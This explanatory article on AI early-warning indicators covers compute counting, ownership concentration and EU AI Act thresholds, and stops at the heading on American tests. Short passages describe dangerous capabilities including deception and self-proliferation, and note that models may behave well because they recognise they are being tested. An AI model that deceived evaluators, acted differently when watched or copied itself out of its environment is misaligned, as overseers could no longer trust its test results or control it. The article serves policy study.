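# Early-warning indicators for compute concentration and dangerous capabilities at frontier AI developers

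## What indicators, thresholds, warnings and sanctions are

An early-warning indicator for artificial intelligence (AI) is a quantity that regulators, researchers or companies measure because they expect it to change before some harm occurs. Examples include the amount of arithmetic used to train a model and a model's score on a test of hacking skill. At the companies that build the most capable models, the people who follow these indicators mostly worry about compute concentration, in which a few actors come to control the computing power, and dangerous capabilities, which are model abilities that could contribute to severe harm.

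The phrase "early warning" was used in disaster management before AI policy existed. UNDRR's *Early warning system*, a definition from the United Nations office for disaster risk, lists four elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, an authoritative warning, and preparedness to respond. If one of them fails, the whole system may fail. The WMO, the UN's weather agency, calls a warning system effective only when people act on its warnings. Much of the argument about AI indicators is about whether people will act on them.

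### Compute, and how to count it

"Compute" means computing power. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs while it trains a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The total is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they run. Their example is one Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds). The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Reaching it in a week would take roughly 53,000 of these chips, even if every chip ran at its rated speed.

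Analysts use FLOP to measure a finished piece of work, but they commonly measure a company's computing capacity in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the AI-trends research organisation Epoch AI, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the Nvidia H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on chips' specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance. It also includes chips that aren't used for training, so a company with many H100-equivalents may be using half of them to answer customers' questions.

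### Frontier developers and dangerous capabilities

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Its median estimate is that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, most of it rented.

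Frontier AI has no exact, agreed boundary. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) loosely defines frontier models as those that are close to, or exceed, the most capable existing models and also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) includes any highly capable general model that *could* have dangerous capabilities, even if none have been found, because many of the precautions it proposes have to start before test results are available. It acknowledges that this definition is too imprecise for a statute. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international body, also defines frontier AI by capability and declines to set a compute figure in its report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Capability-based definitions remain applicable as the technology changes,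 but a company cannot easily tell from them whether a legal duty applies, so legislators have tended to use numerical thresholds.

Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, weapons acquisition, the ability to build new AI systems, and self-proliferation, meaning that a model could break out of its environment and run copies of itself elsewhere. A model capable of cyber-offence, also on the list, finds flaws in software, writes code to exploit them, and evades detection once inside a network. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from general release, saying its hacking abilities had made a significant leap. Ball notes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that some observers doubted the danger, while companies such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase took it seriously enough to join an effort to repair the flaws Mythos had found.

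Shevlane and colleagues test separately for whether a model is able to do harm and whether it is inclined to, and they call the second question alignment. Their deliberately pessimistic rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

### Why compute and capability belong together

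Compute is the input to AI development that outsiders can count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because anyone can copy them easily. Chips are physical objects, and a large training run needs thousands of them, usually in a big data centre that draws a great deal of electricity. A small number of firms dominate the key steps in making chips. A developer can also estimate the FLOP of a training run before it begins, when there is not yet a model to test.

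The harm comes from what a model can do, not from the computation itself. Compute matters here because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Ball describes Mythos as about on trend for its size and computing power. If he is right, an observer who knew those figures had reason to expect a model of roughly that strength, but could not have worked out from the number of operations which systems it would be able to break into.

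The relation between training compute and capability is also weakening somewhat. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run, such as further training on specialized tasks, can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

Evaluators track compute concentration partly to decide where to look, since new dangerous capabilities will probably appear first at the companies with the most compute. Concentration would also be a worry even if every model were harmless. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the news site Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that the use of AI to create or preserve monopolies gets less attention than it deserves. Chip counts are useful for both purposes. One company's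 count is informative about its next model, but it has to be compared with other companies' counts to measure concentration. Governing AI through compute could also make concentration worse, as Sastry and colleagues list centralisation of power among its risks.

### What an indicator can stand for

An indicator is a stand-in for a risk and does not always track it. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. Anderljung and colleagues describe how researchers asked a narrow drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Such a specialised system can fall far below any compute threshold meant for general models, while a very large model may have only benign abilities.

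A capability score is a closer proxy for harm, but still only a proxy. How much damage a skilled model does depends on the tools people later connect to it and on how well society has prepared, and a laboratory test cannot measure either.

Indicators also differ in timing. Economists call a measure leading if it changes before the event of interest and lagging if it changes afterwards. The planned compute of a training run is a leading indicator. So are the test results of smaller models, which Shevlane and colleagues want developers to study for early signs before they train a larger one. A count of injuries or break-ins is a lagging indicator. It is usually more solid evidence than a forecast, but it rises only after the harm has happened. Most measures fall somewhere in between. For example, a test of a model's hacking ability comes after the compute used to train the model but before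 any attack that somebody might carry out with it.

Sources use the word "incident" differently, which causes confusion about whether incident counts give early warning. The World Internet Conference uses it for events with actual consequences, such as physical injury or damage to infrastructure, so its counts rise only after harm has occurred. Shevlane and colleagues include worrying test results under "incident reporting", and a register of those results could give warning months before any harm.

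### From measurement to action

An indicator is useful only if somebody measures it, its value passes a threshold, somebody else learns that it has, and somebody responds.

The developer takes the first measurements, because it has the model before anyone else and its staff know the design. Outside researchers and auditors can repeat or extend the tests if the company gives them access. Cloud companies that rent out chips can check a developer's count of the compute it used. Capability tests fail most often by missing something the model can do. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that they could get much better answers by having it reason step by step. A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Shevlane and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023. Transformer reports that by February 2026 the International AI Safety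 Report was warning that models' growing awareness of being studied had made testing before release harder.

A threshold is a value, fixed in advance, at which a stated duty or response begins. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the leading developers' industry body, compares several kinds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that regulators have mostly set thresholds on compute and developers on capability. The EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each name abilities that trigger stronger safeguards. A threshold could in principle be set on risk itself, as in aviation, where regulators set one on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour.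 The Frontier Model Forum thinks this is hard for AI, which lacks aviation's historical data.

A threshold also needs a consequence. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) uses if-then rules to pair each "key risk indicator" with a "key control indicator", which measures how good the safeguards are. For example, if a model exceeds a given score on a hacking test, the security around it must reach a given standard. Without a number on the "if" side, the rule has no definite trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company zero per cent for quantitative thresholds because its framework named public benchmarks but set no value for any risk.

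The warning then has to reach people who can act on it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a process modelled loosely on how security researchers report software flaws. "Finders", who may be developers or independent researchers, send evidence to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond, before the capability becomes public. Finders have reasons to keep quiet. For example, a company that shares a test result may tip off its rivals about its next product. Vague definitions will also lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability, which overwhelms the coordinator, and others to report too little. In the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, with data to August 2026, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near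 misses.

A developer can respond to a warning by pausing the training run, changing its methods, training a smaller model or restricting the release. Government agencies can secure the systems that a new capability threatens. When no response comes, the usual reason is that nobody is responsible for it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found that in 2024 nobody in the United States was clearly responsible for newer risks such as model autonomy and deception. In other cases, the recipient reads the warning but does not act on it.

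### The 2023 papers, and the line between warning and sanction

Much of this chain's present form comes from two 2023 papers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* appeared in May, and Toby Shevlane introduced it on Google DeepMind's website in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023). It proposed testing weaker models before training, testing the model at intervals during training, having insiders and outsiders test it before release, and testing it again after release as users found new uses for it. The results would inform decisions about training, release and security. Little of this existed yet. One outside group had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation, and the paper called the market for external audits under-developed. It mentioned that a mature regime might require a regulator or auditor to approve a risky training run, but most of the decisions it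 described were the developer's. By May 2024, DeepMind had turned its early-warning work into a company policy with "critical capability levels", as Semafor reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*.

*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July 2023 and shared seven authors with the earlier paper. It asked what should happen if developers did not act on what they found. Anderljung and colleagues judged self-regulation unlikely to suffice because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on released models can fail, and models spread quickly by publication, imitation or theft. They suggested initially using a very large amount of training compute to identify which models to regulate, then introducing compulsory disclosure, safety standards, and an authority with power to enforce them. They also worried that premature rules would lock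 in a poor understanding of the technology and that regulation could entrench the largest companies. Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind co-wrote both papers, so some of the companies that such rules would bind helped design them.

The two proposals differ roughly as a warning differs from a sanction. A warning gives its recipient information without changing who makes the decision. One example is the "qualified alert" that the EU's scientific panel may send to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models. A sanction is a legally enforceable consequence, such as a fine, an order to take corrective action, or exclusion from the market. Anderljung and colleagues take their examples from finance, where regulators publish the names of firms they have penalised, revoke banks' licences, and in the United States can bar individuals from serving as company directors. For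 frontier AI, they also raise the possibility of requiring developers to hold a licence before releasing a model, or even before training one, but would reserve this for the highest-risk activities.

A public warning can act somewhat like a sanction, because it can drive away a company's customers without a legal order. Sanctions require the same measurements as warnings, since a supervisor cannot penalise a breach it cannot detect. Anderljung and colleagues therefore expect regulators to need powers to demand information, inspect sites and require audits.

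## How compute concentration is measured

"Compute concentration" can mean that a few companies own most of the world's AI chips, that a few companies use most of them, that most of them are in a few places, or that a few companies make most of them. The same chips can be much more concentrated by one of these measures than by another. For example, Nvidia may design a chip that Microsoft buys and OpenAI rents, and the chip may be in a data centre in a country where none of the three has its headquarters.

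Ownership is the best-measured aspect of compute concentration. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The industry calls these five companies "hyperscalers" because they run the largest fleets of data centres. Google owns the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself, account for almost 4 million of those.

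Chip-making is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. All makers together had sold roughly 20 million, so Nvidia's share was about 65%.

Location is the least known aspect of compute concentration. Epoch AI does not track which country each chip is in, and its separate survey of large data centres covers a minority of the world's stock. Its estimate that China holds just over 5% of AI compute counts official purchases by companies based in mainland China. It excludes smuggled chips and chips that those companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. At the top of that range, China's share would be about 13%.

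### From Nvidia's accounts to an ownership share

Nobody publishes a register of who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mostly from the maker's revenue and average chip prices, and then divides the chips among buyers. It counts the chips that Google and Amazon design as belonging to those companies.

Nvidia has many customers, so estimating each one's share of its sales takes more evidence. Nvidia tells investors that its largest customers accounted for around half of its data-centre revenue in 2024 and 2025. Financial analysts' estimates for individual companies imply shares of about 21% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta through 2024. Epoch AI's researchers compare these shares with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while the company was investing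 heavily in AI. The researchers thought this unlikely and raised their estimate to about 13%.

They also correct for discounts, because the biggest buyers get more chips per dollar. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. If *h* is one half and *d* is between 5% and 10%, this factor is between 1.03 and 1.06.

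CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, discloses enough to allow a check. It reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024, and it updated the power figure every quarter of 2025. The researchers used these numbers to estimate its fleet, then calculated from the fleet that it should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, which is close to the $5.1 billion it did earn. The five companies behind the 71% figure disclose much less, however, and none of them says how much of its capital spending goes on AI chips.

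To express the uncertainty, the researchers run a Monte Carlo simulation. They draw each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, repeat this many times, and report the median and the middle 90% of the results. For Google's TPUs, the interval runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. It reflects only the uncertainties that the modellers thought to include. Another Epoch AI summary, drawn from the same ownership database, puts the five companies' share of the world's compute at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The two summaries differ by four or five percentage points on the size of the share but by only about one point on how much it rose, so the trend is probably more reliable than the level.

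### What the leading developers use

The newest estimates of compute use come from the AI Chip Users explorer, which Epoch AI launched in September 2026. They describe the end of 2025 and cover research and customer use as well as training.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
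| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's compute depends on how many of the chips sold were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if installation takes one quarter, which would make the share 38%, and 12 million if it takes two, which would make it 51%. The developers' share of all 20 million sold would be 31%.

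The OpenAI figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this, using the power needs of each Nvidia chip model and the mix of models Nvidia was selling. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025, was 1.64 million chips, close to the estimate from power capacity. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, with estimates of 384,000 from power capacity and 506,000 from spending.

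The Anthropic figure depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip. Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide their chips between their AI labs and the rest of the business, so the intervals for those labs are wide. Google DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI.

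Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says that the explorer covers only American developers so far, because Epoch's researchers know that part of the industry better. The explorer also appeared more than eight months after the date it describes. For early warning, that delay is as serious a gap as the missing Chinese companies, because a developer that quadruples its compute every year would have grown about 2.6-fold in that time. Spending figures are available sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a page updated in November 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

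### The concentration ratio and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The simplest measure of concentration is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest few companies. The five-company ratio for chip ownership is 71%, but it would also be 71% in a very different market where one company owned 67% of the world's compute and the other four owned 1% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) distinguishes the two cases. To calculate it, one squares each company's percentage share and adds up the results:

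HHI = *s*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *s*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup>

The index is close to zero when there are many small companies and reaches 10,000 when there is only one. If the five hyperscalers split their 71% equally, each would have 14.2%, and together they would contribute about 1,008 to the index (5 × 14.2²). In the lopsided case, the same 71% would contribute 4,493.

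The actual split is uneven. The table uses rounded estimates of each company's holdings at the end of 2025 and a world total of 20 million.

| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| Total | 14.25 | 71% | 1,239 |

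The other 29% belongs to many owners, and there is no full breakdown. The largest is probably CoreWeave, with about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or 4.3%. These owners would add about 120 points to the index if they were all as large as CoreWeave and almost nothing if they were all tiny, so the index for chip ownership is between 1,240 and 1,360.

American competition authorities use the same index to screen mergers. Their 2023 guidelines, on the Department of Justice website, call a market highly concentrated above 1,800 and presume a merger illegal if it leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100 points. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the 2010 guidelines set these thresholds at 2,500 and 200, and that it was unclear whether courts would accept the agencies' renewed emphasis on market structure. Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger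 Guidelines* criticizes the presumption as a return to older theories of harm. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, cites the 2023 guidelines as current.

By this standard, ownership of AI chips is not highly concentrated. A merger between companies with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, so if Microsoft bought Amazon, the index would rise by about 440 points and could still be just under 1,800. A merger of Google and Amazon would push it above 1,800. However, the five hyperscalers increased their combined share from 63% to 71% by buying chips rather than merging, and merger guidelines do not cover chip purchases. The EU's training-compute threshold would not detect this increase either, because it applies to one model at a time.

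The result also depends heavily on what one counts as the market. For chip-making, Nvidia's 65% share alone contributes more than 4,200 points, well over twice the guidelines' threshold for a highly concentrated market. For use, the five developers' shares of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide contribute only about 325 points. Treating frontier development as a separate market made up of only these five companies gives about 2,220 points on the same estimates, but that figure is too high because it leaves out Chinese developers and everyone else. Competition authorities define a market by asking what customers could switch to. Nobody has settled that question for AI compute, and an indicator built on the index would need a fixed market definition before anyone could set a threshold for it.

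### How quickly a share can grow

A developer's share of the world's compute rises when its own compute grows faster than the total. If a developer's compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, the developer's share after *t* years is (4/3)<sup>*t*</sup> times its starting value. The share doubles when (4/3)<sup>*t*</sup> = 2, so *t* = ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years.

Epoch AI illustrates where these growth rates lead, rounding the doubling time to 2.5 years. It starts with OpenAI and Anthropic together at 20% of the world's compute, near the top of its estimate for the end of 2025. Their share would reach 40% after one doubling and 80% after two, a little under five years from the start. Within six years they would need more compute than exists, so the growth rates have to converge before then.

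The rates have some support from recent data. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock tripled in 2025. But this is two years of data for one company, and Epoch AI's researcher warns that it isn't enough to establish a trend. The doubling time is also very sensitive to the growth rates. If the world's compute grew 3.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the developer's share would take 5.2 years to double. Supply may well be speeding up. Epoch AI estimates that the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

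Spending data from 2026 do not establish whether leading AI developers' compute is growing faster than the world's. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that trend held, Anthropic's compute would be growing roughly fivefold a year. But hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. If Anthropic paid that increase on everything it rented, its compute would be growing only about threefold a year, no faster than the world's did in 2025.

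Financing could eventually slow the growth of the leading developers' compute. Once they have absorbed most of the compute that others now use, they can keep quadrupling their own only if the whole industry more than doubles its capital spending, already near $1 trillion, every year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's building programme and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

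### Whose compute is Anthropic's?

Anthropic is a hard case for all of these measures because it rents most of its compute. Its share is close to zero when compute is counted by owner, because the 1.19 million H100-equivalents it used at the end of 2025 belonged mainly to Amazon and Google and count toward their shares. Counted by use, Anthropic had about 7% of the compute in operation and ranked third among the five developers.

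A 2026 deal shows how measures of ownership and use can differ. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis belonging to xAI (now SpaceXAI), and part of its sister site for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The ownership index did not change because no chips changed owner, but the deal was one of the year's largest shifts in training capacity. Compared with the end-2025 estimates, it reduces the compute available to SpaceXAI by about half and increases the compute available to Anthropic by a quarter.

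A developer's compute total also depends on whether it includes the compute cloud providers use to serve the developer's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own services, which uses roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI counts this compute as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for it. OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent compute at Microsoft, so Epoch AI excludes it, although including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%.

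Whether to measure compute by who uses it or who owns it depends on the danger being tracked. Anthropic decides what to train on the chips it rents, so data on use better indicate where a dangerous capability may appear. Ownership data are more useful for identifying who could charge a developer more or cut it off, because the owners decide whether to renew the lease and at what price. A regulator concerned with both dangers needs figures for use and ownership, and a record of the contracts that link them.

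### Is concentration a danger?

The best-documented worry is market power. A cloud company that controls scarce chips can favour some developers over others or charge them more, and it may also compete with them. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of AI partnerships in January 2025, its then chair, Lina Khan, said such partnerships can lock developers in and deprive start-ups of key inputs.

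A second worry is political power. A government may hesitate to punish a few companies if its agencies and the wider economy rely on them for computing. No index of chip ownership measures this influence, but governments are acting as if they take the risk seriously. Epoch AI reports that 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for projects that governments outside the United States support in order to have their own computing capacity. Companies own most of these projects, so they spread compute across more countries without necessarily bringing it into public ownership.

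Concentration also creates shared points of failure. One campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly 40% of Anthropic's estimated total. A fire, power cut or break-in there would badly affect one developer, while a security flaw in Nvidia's chips could affect most of the industry at once. The relevant figures for these risks are shares of compute by site and by chipmaker, and ownership shares are little help.

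However, fewer large actors may be easier to supervise, since an inspector can visit a handful of companies but not thousands. Sastry and colleagues rely partly on this argument in their case for governing AI through chips. The argument is strongest for cloud companies. Four of the five hyperscalers rent out compute, so a supervisor with access to their records could find out who is running very large training jobs on much of the world's capacity.

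Supervising only the five hyperscalers would leave out enough compute for a serious developer. The 29% of compute outside them comes to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI calculates that 1 million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, although GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind the current frontier. Having few actors also makes the supervisor more dependent on each of them for information, and makes shutting one down more disruptive. So although concentration probably makes problems easier to detect, it probably also makes it harder to punish the company responsible.

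### What competition authorities have found

The FTC studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships Amazon and Google each have with Anthropic. In January 2024, the agency ordered the five companies to provide information under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it conduct market studies. According to the FTC, the partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and the three cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon and Google) also develop their own AI models. FTC staff found that the partnerships give the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information that may be unavailable to others. MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025) summarises another concern, that the partnerships may affect access to computing resources and engineering talent.

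These were possible effects on competition, and the report made no finding on whether anyone had broken the law. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported the report only in part and stressed that AI could drive innovation and economic growth (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Ferguson later became the agency's chairman.

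Since then, American authorities have mostly let AI deals proceed. Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pattern of large deals to secure AI inputs or infrastructure drawing limited in-depth review and no enforcement. The authorities may also be getting less information about deals, because in February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down rules that had required companies to disclose more when they notify a merger. Some deals fall outside the notification rules altogether, such as when an established company hires a start-up's founders and engineers and takes a non-exclusive licence to its technology, without buying shares or assets. Nvidia's $20 billion arrangement with Groq, a start-up that specialises in running AI models, combined a licence with the hiring of Groq's leaders. It concerns chip-making, where the index is already highest. Ferguson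 said in January 2026 that the FTC had begun to examine whether companies structure such deals to avoid notification.

European authorities have been more active, though not mainly on chips. In the first half of 2026 the European Commission imposed interim measures on Meta in its first abuse-of-dominance case centred on AI, and published a draft overhaul of its merger guidelines. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority resolved a long investigation of the cloud market and opened a new one into Microsoft's software licensing, which can affect what customers pay to use a rival's cloud.

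## Training compute and company size as legal thresholds

Lawmakers have to decide which companies a frontier AI law will cover before anyone knows which models will be dangerous. Most have started with the compute a developer uses to train a model, and American states have added the developer's annual revenue. Each figure describes one model or one company, so neither measures compute concentration.

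### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

*N* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. For each token the model predicts, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Calculating how to correct the parameter then takes about 4 more.

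Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. With 405 billion parameters and the same data, the total is about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, well above the threshold. Meta's Llama 3 405B is this size, and Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR put the model's training compute at about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

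The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, but many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and counting all of them gives 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The lower figure is the right one because the legal tests count operations, and unused parameters add none. DeepSeek-V3 therefore probably fell below the EU's threshold, even though it was close to the best model in the world when it was released.

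A developer can also estimate compute from how many chips it uses, how fast they are and how long they run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a fourth factor, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. In one of the Commission's examples, 200,000 hours on A100 chips at 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation come to about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

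The same method shows that the legal thresholds are now small relative to the largest developers' computing capacity. A training run using all of OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents, at half of an H100's peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second, would pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a little over three hours and 10<sup>26</sup> in about 32 hours. No real run could use the whole fleet, since the chips are in several places and many serve customers, but a run on a tenth of it would still pass 10<sup>26</sup> in two weeks.

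### The European test

Under the AI Act, a developer first has to determine whether its model is "general-purpose". The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That much compute is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a lot of data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that the draft had proposed 10<sup>22</sup>. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the draft relied on unrepresentative smaller models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

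A stricter test identifies general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act's *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, applies this label to any model with "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) presents this threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

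A developer can contest the presumption, but it has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a capable model safe, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Because the standard is relative to the best models of the day, a developer that would have lost this argument in 2024 might win it with the same model in 2027.

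The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider. As Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* sets out, these include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute. They also cover the model's inputs and outputs, benchmark results and reach, with a high market impact presumed once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Europe's test therefore depends less on compute than the threshold alone suggests, although someone must first notice the smaller model.

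Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on which operations count. The European Commission includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including discarded samples. It excludes safety testing, failed synthetic-data experiments, and the training of a "parent" model whose abilities a developer transfers to a smaller one (distillation). If a developer uses its 405-billion-parameter model to generate a trillion tokens of private training data for a 70-billion-parameter model, each token takes about two operations per parameter of the larger model. This adds 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to the smaller model's 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total of 7.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> is still below the threshold because the 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> used to train the parent does not count.

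Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could report 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in good faith when the true figure was just over 10<sup>25</sup>.

The Commission normally treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, that is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold for a model trained from scratch. A group that fine-tuned such a model for hacking could use a hundredth of that amount and stay outside the law's provider duties.

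Keeping a model in-house does not guarantee an exemption, as Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The guidelines treat a model as on the EU market if its developer uses it internally for processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. But the guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret it differently.

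### The American tests

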